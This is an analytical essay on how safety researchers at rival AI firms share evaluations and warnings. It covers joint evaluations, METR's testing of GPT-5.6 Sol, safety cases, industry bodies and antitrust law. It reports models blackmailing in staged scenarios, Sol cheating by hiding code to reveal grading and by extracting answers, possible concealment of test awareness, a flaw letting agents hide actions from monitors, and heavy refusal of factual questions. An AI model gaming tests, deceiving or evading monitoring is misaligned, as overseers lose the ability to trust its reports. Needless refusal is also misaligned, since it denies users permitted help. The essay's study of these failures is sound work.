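The gap almost disappears in the last row, which concerns a cause. Safety researchers were nearly unanimous that an off switch is not enough, but only mildly inclined to accept one of the best-known explanations of why an AI might resist being turned off. They seem to agree more on the danger than on its cause. This evidence is thin, however. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Most came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, and Field didn't report results by employer.

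Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. In the survey, 63 per cent of respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things as means to them, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that answer, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also gave respondents short texts on AI risk, and their opinions hardly changed.

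*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had done so before, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Most of the company researchers saw a clear path to automation through gradual improvement, while several academics saw major obstacles that would require new ideas.

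Those interviewed offered competing explanations for this split. One former company researcher said people inside the companies had repeatedly seen arguments about AI's limits proved wrong. A doctoral student said academics who talk about an intelligence explosion risk ridicule. Others pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. If believers choose to work at frontier developers, staff at rival firms will agree with one another whether or not they are right.

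The companies' researchers also disagreed among themselves. One of the seven rejected what he called an "all or nothing" picture and expected change to be gradual and visible. The divide between company and university researchers may have changed since the interviews, given that most signers of the September 2026 paper were academics or worked at research institutes.

The sample has weaknesses. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. The interviewers recruited ten of them through personal contacts and recommendations, which tends to bring in people who already take the subject seriously. The seven company employees were research scientists, and the study doesn't report how many worked on safety.

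### Objections from outside the field

Some experts think the concern is exaggerated. Yann LeCun, who pioneered neural networks alongside Hinton and Bengio, puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at effectively zero, according to Field's survey. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 per cent. HotNews.ro notes in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* that LeCun did not help write the September 2026 paper, but that alone doesn't tell us what he thinks of its argument.

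Several of Field's respondents objected to extending trends on a graph. One observed that if transistors kept shrinking as they have, they would eventually be smaller than physics allows. This is a fair objection to one estimate that Chan and colleagues use, a tentative extrapolation in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. It applies much less to the monitorability paper, because that paper's central claim depends on how a transformer works today.

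Other critics prioritize harms that are already happening. Ahmed and colleagues describe a separate community, usually known as AI ethics, that often opposes AI safety for this reason. One survey respondent thought unethical companies were a more pressing danger than evil machines, and another listed fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. This is largely a disagreement about values, so evidence about how models reason would not settle it. A critic could accept every causal claim in both papers and still want a company to spend its money on the people its products are harming now.

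### Agreement on disclosure, but not on limits

Both joint papers call for measurement and disclosure, and almost all the participants interviewed by Field and colleagues favoured transparency, such as compulsory reporting on how far AI has taken over AI research. They disagreed about red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. One company researcher thought that any limit set now would look "pretty silly" later, and another expected that checking compliance would be "a nightmare". A forecaster at a non-profit thought that a precise limit, such as a score on a test, gradually stops tracking the danger it is meant to capture, while a vague one is impossible to enforce.

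The monitorability paper doesn't specify what result should lead a manager to stop a release, because its signers considered it unclear how much monitorability is enough for safety. They also had no agreed way to measure it. Three months later, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) still described efficient measurement as an open problem and proposed partial substitutes based on how readable and complete the written reasoning is.

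The table below scores safety staff and research leaders at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on Haas's four criteria.

| Criterion | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Principled beliefs | Probably shared | Staff at all three signed a paper on preventing harm from AI that people can't oversee. Ahmed and colleagues found common moral convictions across the wider field. No survey has compared the values of staff at the three firms. |
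| Causal beliefs | Strong on monitoring, partial elsewhere | Korbak and colleagues set out a specific mechanism with 22 signers from the three firms. Chan and colleagues had only a few senior company signers, none listed at Google DeepMind, and describe their evidence as preliminary. |
| Notions of validity | Weak | Korbak and colleagues called for standard tests because none existed, and did not say what result would be good enough. |
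| Common policy enterprise | Partial | Both papers favour measurement and disclosure. Researchers who spoke to Field and colleagues split over red lines, and the company signers of both papers spoke only for themselves. |

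## Tests that rival firms accept as evidence

Two safety researchers can agree that AI models sometimes hide what they are doing and still disagree about whether a particular model does. To settle this, they need a test they both trust. Developers publish plenty of test results, but one company's result is weak evidence to staff at another unless they know how it was produced.

### What a rival needs to know

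The researcher whose programming model tried to contact the internet in three of 200 tasks tells a colleague at a rival developer, who wants to know whether his own company should worry. He has to ask what threat she was testing for, because three attempts to download a missing software library matter less than three attempts to copy files to an outside server. He needs the tasks, or enough of them to see how long and difficult they are. He also needs to know how she ran the model, including which tools it had, whether any safety filters were on, and which harness, or scaffold, she used. The harness is the software that gives a model its tasks and carries out its commands, and a model may do badly just because the harness doesn't suit it.

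Safety researchers at rival firms need to agree on a scoring rule, because the one who ran the test may have counted an attempt that the model abandoned halfway, and the other might not. They also need a threshold, a rate at which both companies would agree that something has to change. Finally, someone other than the researcher who ran the test must be able to run it again.

Repetition matters because small tests are imprecise. Three attempts in 200 tasks give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 4.3 per cent for the true rate. If the colleague runs the same tasks on his company's model and counts eight attempts, the two models may still have the same true rate. If he uses different tasks and a different harness, neither of them can tell what caused the difference.

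### High and critical levels in the safety frameworks

The companies' safety frameworks are an obvious place to look for agreed thresholds. METR identified nine common elements in its comparison of twelve frameworks, last updated in December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for release, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of the model's weights, the internal numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Nine frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger protection. Only seven commit to capability elicitation, which means testing hard enough to bring out everything the model can do. Without that commitment, a model may score low only because the testers stopped too early.

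Companies' thresholds differ even where they use the same words. For example, OpenAI would rate a model "high" if it could guide someone with a basic technical education through making a known biological weapon. Amazon would rate the same model "critical" if the help went beyond what public research and tools already offer and the person could reliably make and use the weapon. Microsoft would rate it "high" if the person counted as medium-skilled and "critical" if they counted as low-skilled.

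The definitions for cyberattacks diverge in a similar way.

| Company and level | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, high | Give an attacker of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks |
| OpenAI, high | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| Amazon, critical | Let someone with undergraduate-level knowledge find new, valuable flaws and automate attacks on them |
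| Microsoft, critical | Give a low-skilled attacker meaningful help with finding and exploiting major flaws, or let experts carry out new strategies against well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new attacks from a general goal |

Amazon's "critical" level looks closer to the "high" levels at Microsoft and OpenAI than to their "critical" ones. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Astra might be "critical" for cyberattacks. An Amazon manager who read the word in her company's sense would have underestimated the model. Google DeepMind calls every threshold a "Critical Capability Level". Anthropic had set no cyber threshold in the version of its safety policy that METR compared, which the company has since replaced.

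Companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021, whereas Amazon uses whatever else is publicly available. As public tools improve, the same model looks less dangerous by Amazon's measure but not by OpenAI's.

Companies often judge a model's ability to automate AI research by comparing it with their own employees. A model reaches OpenAI's high level if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic asked whether a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and Google DeepMind asks whether it could replace any Google team working on improving AI at a similar cost. An outsider can't repeat any of these tests without knowing how productive those employees are.

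xAI prefers numbers. Its condition for release is that a model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. But this measures whether the model refuses, while the other companies' thresholds mostly concern what it could do if it didn't. A knowledgeable model that refused 96 per cent of the questions would satisfy xAI and might still be critical at Amazon. Microsoft defends its verbal thresholds as more flexible while the science is young, which is reasonable, but two careful people can apply a verbal threshold to the same results and disagree.

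The law has not supplied a common test either, because both California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice let developers choose their own thresholds. The California law defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The European code asks developers to set measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model being assessed has not reached.

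### The joint evaluation of 2025

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and on 27 August they published the results together. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) describes its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies used the developer API, and each relaxed some external safety filters that would have interfered with the tests, so the results describe models with weaker safeguards than usual.

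Anthropic had a version of Claude act as an automated auditor, playing the user in thousands of long conversations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack, when their instructions encouraged it. o3 resisted such requests about as well as Claude Sonnet 4. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In a separate set of staged dilemmas, o3 used blackmail in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent, but Anthropic had to change the scenarios for those two models, so their figures aren't comparable with those of the other models. Anthropic found no model from either company to be severely misaligned.

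OpenAI found that two Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in its tests of factual accuracy, which allowed no internet searches. OpenAI's o3 refused far less often and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. On one of the tests, the ratio of right to wrong answers was roughly the same for all three models. Which model a company would prefer therefore depends on whether it counts only wrong answers or only right ones.

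OpenAI tested for deception by running 13 staged tasks 100 times each. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then faced a strong reason to use it. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 had the lowest average deception rates, and the two companies' models hardly differed overall.

Some of the most useful findings were about flaws in the tests, which could have misled a rival who saw only the scores for either company's models. OpenAI's automatic grader made the Claude models look easier to trick into giving forbidden answers than o3 and o4-mini. When OpenAI's staff read the answers, they concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. In one case, a landlord wanted wording that would disguise discrimination. Opus 4 told him to apply fair housing law equally to everyone, but the grader marked this as a failure. Anthropic's harness,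 built for Claude, caused problems for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with its tool commands in about 6 per cent of conversations.

OpenAI said the exercise supported its view that models that reason before answering are generally more robust, and that Anthropic's findings mostly matched its existing research priorities. It also valued tests in areas it had emphasised less, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders, and wanted more standardised test harnesses for future rounds. Bowman and colleagues said the exchange had taught Anthropic about its own models' limitations and helped it improve its tools. All six models were already on sale, so no launch depended on the results, and OpenAI released GPT-5 before the results were published. The exercise is good evidence that rival safety teams can examine each other's models, but weak evidence that doing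 so changes managers' decisions.

Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated work like the joint tests with OpenAI to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it took so much organising. They thought that publishing test materials would reach more developers. Briefly's short summary, *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, reports that soon after the tests Anthropic withdrew the special access it had granted for them, in a dispute over terms of use. Any repeat depends on both companies granting such access again.

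### Three results from one model

In June 2026, the same runs of one model produced time horizon estimates of about 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the test used over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

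METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released, and detected more cheating than it had in any public model tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal how the test would judge the final answer. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

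The rule for scoring cheating can change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model attempts an eight-hour task ten times, succeeds honestly four times, fails three times and cheats three times. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40 per cent. If the testers exclude those runs, it is four out of seven, or 57 per cent. If cheating counts as success, it is 70 per cent. The model's horizon is shorter than eight hours under the first rule and longer under the other two.

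| How METR counts cheating by Sol | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, and 270 hours is far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

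Suppose two managers read METR's results before a release. The one who is eager to release Sol relies on the 11.3-hour figure. It comes from METR's usual rule, so nobody chose it to make Sol look safe, and it puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR also concluded that Sol would not fully automate AI research or reach OpenAI's critical level for self-improvement. He sees nothing new in these results and wants to go ahead with the release.

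The cautious one focuses on the upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. She also thinks finding holes in a test environment is a dangerous skill, especially in a model that will run on customers' computers. She wants longer tasks and a better-sealed environment before she agrees to anything.

Both managers have quoted METR correctly, but the eager one is wrong to rely on 11.3 hours, because METR based its reassuring conclusion on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI. METR was able to make more use of the time horizon when it judged an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be a low-risk improvement. It estimated that model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The cautious manager would also be wrong to treat 270 hours as a measure of research ability, because that figure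 gives the model credit for tasks where it stole the answer.

How a test should score cheating depends on the threat. For automated research, cheating should count as failure, because copied answers don't produce discoveries. For a model that might break out of a secure environment, successful cheating is closer to a demonstration of the danger. Two companies could agree on the tasks and the harness and still report different risks if they hadn't first agreed on how to score cheating.

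A rival would also want to know how independent the tester was. OpenAI had the right to review METR's text and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Safety cases

A test score measures how a model did on some tasks. To decide on a release, a manager also needs an argument that connects the score to what will happen outside the test. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents safety cases as one way for developers to explain why a system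 is safe enough to develop or release. Safe enough here means that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

The case for the imagined programming model might start from the 15,000 unauthorised network attempts a day that a million tasks would produce. The team claims that the sandbox, a sealed environment for running the model, blocks 99 per cent of them, leaving 150, and that a monitoring system catches 90 per cent of those, leaving 15. It claims that 15 a day is tolerable because the model holds no sensitive data.

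Setting the argument out like this makes it easier to attack. A researcher at a rival company might point out that the attempts that get past the sandbox are probably the cleverest, so the monitor may catch far fewer than 90 per cent of them. She can make this objection without access to the model. If she is right, the number could be closer to 150 than to 15.

A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to customers. The company also concluded from the attack on Hugging Face that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. A safety case that depended entirely on the sandbox could have looked sound in June 2026 and failed a month later.

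The obvious weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it and chooses the evidence. A team with a launch date may look for an argument that lets it launch on time. It would help if someone with no stake in the launch tried to prove the case wrong.

### Rules for safety research

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) calls for such attempts to become routine. Most AI research tries to show that a system can do something, whereas safety research has to show that a system won't do something, even under pressure. A score of 99.9 per cent may be excellent for a product, but for safety the remaining 0.1 per cent matters more.

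Navaie proposes eight principles, including that researchers should publish their plans, code and data, report failed experiments, and match the strength of each claim to the evidence. They should also commission at least one independent team to try to break any major safety claim. A company could keep dangerous or commercially sensitive material private, but it would have to list what it had withheld, explain why, and offer some way of checking the claim. Following the principles would make research easier to check, but Navaie does not claim that it would certify any AI system as safe.

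In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28 per cent, and Navaie, who proposed the principles, classified the papers alone. Still, the result fits the 2025 exercise, in which Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own tests on the other's models and did not set out to reproduce the other's findings.

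A company that adopted the principles alone would spend time on replication and give its rivals useful code while they kept theirs private. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem, which suggests that journals, research funders or several developers would have to act together.

### When every test misses the same thing

Agreeing on tests also carries a risk, because companies that all use the same test will all miss the same faults, and their matching results will make managers overconfident. Suppose a test has a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous behaviour. If three companies run it on similar models, the chance that all three miss the behaviour may stay close to 30 per cent. With three independent tests, each as good as the first, it falls to 2.7 per cent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

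Serious tests run by capable people can still miss failures. OpenAI's pre-release tests missed failures in the company's long-running model, and a rival that had adopted those tests as an industry standard would probably have missed the same failures.

A model that can recognise tests is a harder problem, because every test may be affected at once. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Sol mentioned being tested much less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. As Transformer explains, Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or may have recognised them without writing this down. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected Sol's fairly open misbehaviour, but said it could become more worried if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks nobody can rule this out without deep access to a developer's internal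 systems, which is an argument for placing evaluators inside the companies.

The usual reply is that companies should run different tests and let outsiders run their own. Bowman and colleagues argue that no single team can explore all the useful scenarios. The 2025 tests support this, because OpenAI had developed its deception tasks mainly against its own smaller reasoning models and Anthropic had designed its staged dilemmas around Claude's known faults. OpenAI has since added a test that replays real users' conversations with a new model in place of the old one. In about one in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI's employees, Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to. This kind of test still has gaps, but they are probably different from those of an invented scenario.

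Outsiders have also found vulnerabilities that a developer missed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research discovered several in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two evaluators had not verified the fixes.

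Varied tests reduce the problem, but probably by less than the 2.7 per cent in the example suggests, because the same few organisations do much of the outside work. Apollo helped OpenAI design its deception tasks, an Apollo staff member helped arrange the 2025 exercise, and Apollo later tested Sol. METR tested Sol and examined OpenAI's internal system. If these groups share a mistaken assumption about how a dangerous model would behave, another of their tests won't reveal it.

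Variety also makes results harder to compare, and both companies warned readers in 2025 not to draw exact comparisons between their models. A sensible compromise would be a small common set of tasks, with the harness and scoring rule fixed in advance, plus private tests that each company and evaluator designs separately. It would be harder to train a model to pass the private tests, but a rival would have little reason to trust their results unless an evaluator that both companies accepted could run them.

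## How safety knowledge passes between firms, and what the law allows

If the researcher whose model tried to contact the internet wants to warn a counterpart at a rival developer, she can publish her finding, tell him privately, pass it through an industry group, or leave it to an outside evaluator who works with both companies. US competition law does little to restrict such a warning, though her employment contract may. Competition law is much stricter if the two companies then agree to delay their models.

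### Papers, job moves and private talk

A published paper reaches every rival at once and raises few legal problems, because its contents are no longer secret. A safety team that reads the monitorability paper learns why written reasoning is useful and how training could spoil it. But companies have good reasons to leave out their training methods, results on unreleased models and details that would help an attacker. Papers also take months to write, which is too slow to help a rival releasing a model in three weeks.

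People who change jobs carry some of what the papers omit, such as which experiments failed and which alarms were false. Jan Leike, who jointly led an OpenAI team working on the control of highly capable AI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 to lead similar research. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", had also worked at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). California, where both companies are based, does not enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Employees who move may use their general skills and experience, but they can't take documents or reveal secrets. Their knowledge of their old employer also starts to go out of date once they leave.

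Private conversation is faster. In *Cooperation between Rivals* (1987), Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described how it works between competitors. He interviewed managers at American steel minimills, small plants that make steel from scrap, and found that engineers at nearly all of the companies traded know-how, sometimes with direct rivals. An engineer with a problem would call someone he knew at another plant. The other engineer would usually help if the answer wasn't vital to his own plant's success, and would expect a favour in return.

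Von Hippel analysed this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. Suppose two companies each know one useful technique. A technique is worth 10 to any company that has it, plus another 3 to a company that has it alone. If both keep quiet, each gets 13. If they trade, each has two techniques and gets 20. A company that takes without giving gets 23 and leaves the other with 10, so both are tempted to cheat in a single trade. Engineers who expect to need each other again, however, have a reason to be fair. If having a technique alone were worth an extra 15 instead of 3, each company would get 25 by keeping quiet, and trading would leave both worse off.

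A warning about a hazard usually has little value as a secret. A developer may win some customers when a rival's model does damage, but the accident can also bring lawsuits and stricter rules for the whole industry. A technique for making models behave well is worth more as a secret, since it can also make them more useful to customers. Von Hippel's theory therefore suggests that safety staff at rival firms will trade warnings more readily than fixes.

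Warnings about AI safety can be harder to check than the tips steel engineers share with rivals. A steel engineer can often see fairly soon whether a tip works, but checking a warning about rare model behaviour may take thousands of runs. It also requires the test materials of the researcher who gave the warning, and those belong to her employer. She can easily suggest over coffee that a counterpart check whether a model goes online when told not to, but her suggestion isn't evidence that it does. Informal contact also carries a personal risk, since OpenAI has dismissed researchers over contacts outside the company.

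### The Frontier Model Forum

A formal channel can remove that risk, because the employer has approved it in advance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety research and common practices, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. By July 2026, Elon Musk's xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, was the only major frontier developer that had not joined, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

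In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that someone could exploit to defeat a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The researcher's finding would probably fall under the agreement if the attempts to go online looked like a way around a safeguard. Her company's release date, prices and computing budget would not, and the distinction is roughly the same under competition law.

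Members decide what to report and share the reports in confidence. This makes them more willing to be frank, but it also prevents outsiders from counting the warnings or tracing a manager's decision to one of them. The agreement shows that the companies have a lawful way to warn each other about hazards, but not how much they use it.

### Evaluators who work with several companies

An outside evaluator can compare models in a way that no single developer can. METR, for example, has measured both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It can also learn from one company what to look for at another. If METR found a gap in one developer's monitoring, it could test for the same gap at other companies without naming the first.

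The evaluator's contract limits what else it can pass on. OpenAI has the right to review METR's text on Sol, so rivals read only what OpenAI has allowed METR to publish. Evaluators also usually start when a model is almost finished and leave after a few weeks.

In September 2026 two companies promised to change this. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the most advanced development so that safeguards can keep up. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, and in November OpenAI reached an agreement with four outside organisations.

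An embedded evaluator could watch a training run and read internal discussions while managers still had decisions to make. An organisation with evaluators at two companies might recognise at one a failure it had already seen at the other. But a developer that opens its internal records will want stricter secrecy in return, so evaluators may learn more but be allowed to share less of it. They also have to be careful with commercial information. If an evaluator told each company when the other planned to release a model, and both held back their releases as a result, a court could treat this as an agreement between the companies, made through a go-between.

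Government testers also see models from several companies. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested such models for three years. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out plans to work with developers on best practice, which could later feed into formal standards. The institute does not seek to make the new practices compulsory. It wants them partly because risks now appear during development, before any release.

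The American equivalent is in a weaker position. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told reporters that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Some critics fear the White House could soften the center's findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

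### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body in July 2026. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would fund it, but independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board. According to TechCentral, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. The rules would cover frontier models from any country, but exempt start-ups and universities.

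Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all welcomed the idea. Amodei had argued in June for something tougher, a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, like the one that regulates aviation. Neither these four nor Hassabis explained how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a standards body together before Amodei's essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they meant to go ahead without government oversight. They had wanted federal backing, but a draft White House order did not win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards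 Authority for Frontier AI*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first (李, 2026, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*).

The Authority would have four main jobs:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
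- spelling out how companies should carry out promises they have already made voluntarily
- certifying outside auditors.

The rules on incidents could matter most to the researcher. She now needs permission to warn a rival and may not get it. Under a common rule, her company would have to report what she found. Certified auditors could also give the two companies an evaluator they both accept.

Judging by the candidates, the planners seem to want political cover as well as technical skill. For chief executive, chair and similar posts, the working group considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. It also considered the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to the government's testing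 center, were candidates for scientific adviser. Safety staff would probably trust either of them, but a rival could question their independence because METR tests the same companies' models and Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

The planners disagreed about whether the Authority should run tests itself. Some thought the government's center had too few resources for the testing that frontier models now need, and wanted to supplement its work. They had not decided how to avoid duplicating that work, and they had no settled definition of a frontier model and no rules for membership. 李 reports that they did not initially expect to assess Meta or most developers of open-source models (models that anyone can download), though the standards could cover these developers if their models became capable enough.

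Some people in the debate worried that the Authority would let three companies write rules for competitors who had no say in them. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another body would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create organisations to answer public concern. Enforcement is an even larger gap, because the companies have not explained what the Authority could do to a developer that failed a test, or what would stop that developer from leaving. By comparison, US law requires most stockbrokers to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business.

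The Authority is best regarded as a plan, though reports sometimes describe it as if it already existed. According to the detailed accounts from late September, a working group was still discussing who would lead it and what it would do, and the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. These details all come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, but OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on such a body.

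### The White House Accord

The government did back a looser arrangement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use
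2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
4. an independent committee of the board that reads both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. This is the only part of the Accord that directly moves knowledge between firms, although an auditor that worked for several of them could also pass knowledge along.

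Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and no agency supervises it. The National Law Review points out that the Accord leaves open who counts as independent, what auditors must test and whether anyone will publish the results. A company can hire and pay its own auditor and keep the report to itself. The board committee is more promising for safety staff, because a bad finding can reach it without going through the executive who wants to launch. But the committee doesn't have to take any particular action in response.

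Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, dismissed the approach in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026): "Self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure." Self-regulation in other industries has had more mixed results.

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed deadlines for the Accord, listed in CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance. An outsider could check whether a company had hired an auditor, but not whether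 its minimum standards were any good, since each company sets its own.

### Why the law distinguishes a warning from a slowdown

Rival companies that meet to discuss standards have to be careful about what they agree to, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on dealings between competitors, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company that delays a model on its own doesn't break it, whatever its reason.

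If there is an agreement, a court looks at what it covers. Judges condemn some agreements almost automatically, including plain deals between rivals to fix prices or limit output, because they nearly always hurt customers. For most others, judges weigh the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

After the researcher's warning, the rival tests his own model, finds the same behaviour and repairs the sandbox. Customers get safer products, and competition is unharmed because both companies still choose their own prices and release dates. If the two chief executives instead agree that neither company will train a larger model until March, customers have to wait for something they might have had sooner if the companies had competed. A lawyer for those customers would call this agreement a limit on output.

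An agreement between competitors may be illegal even if its motive is good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional code that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous structures. The court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. An AI developer that defended an agreement to stop racing by saying that racing is unsafe would be making a similar claim. It might reply that the agreement was temporary and narrow, or that customers don't benefit from products nobody can control, but it would be taking a considerable risk.

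In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department stated that companies could share information about cyberattacks if they took proper care. They meant technical information, such as the signs of an attack and the defences against it, not prices, costs, customers, output or strategic plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the 2014 statement is a useful model for reports of threats and flaws, but that it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development, their models' capabilities or the timing of releases.

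Shared tests fall between the two. Managers learn nothing about a competitor's plans from an agreement on how to measure monitorability. An agreement not to sell any model below a certain score would delay some releases, and a court would probably ask whether the score measured safety and whether smaller companies could meet it. Mondaq advises companies to define any joint work narrowly, keep commercially sensitive information out of it, and continue to make their own decisions.

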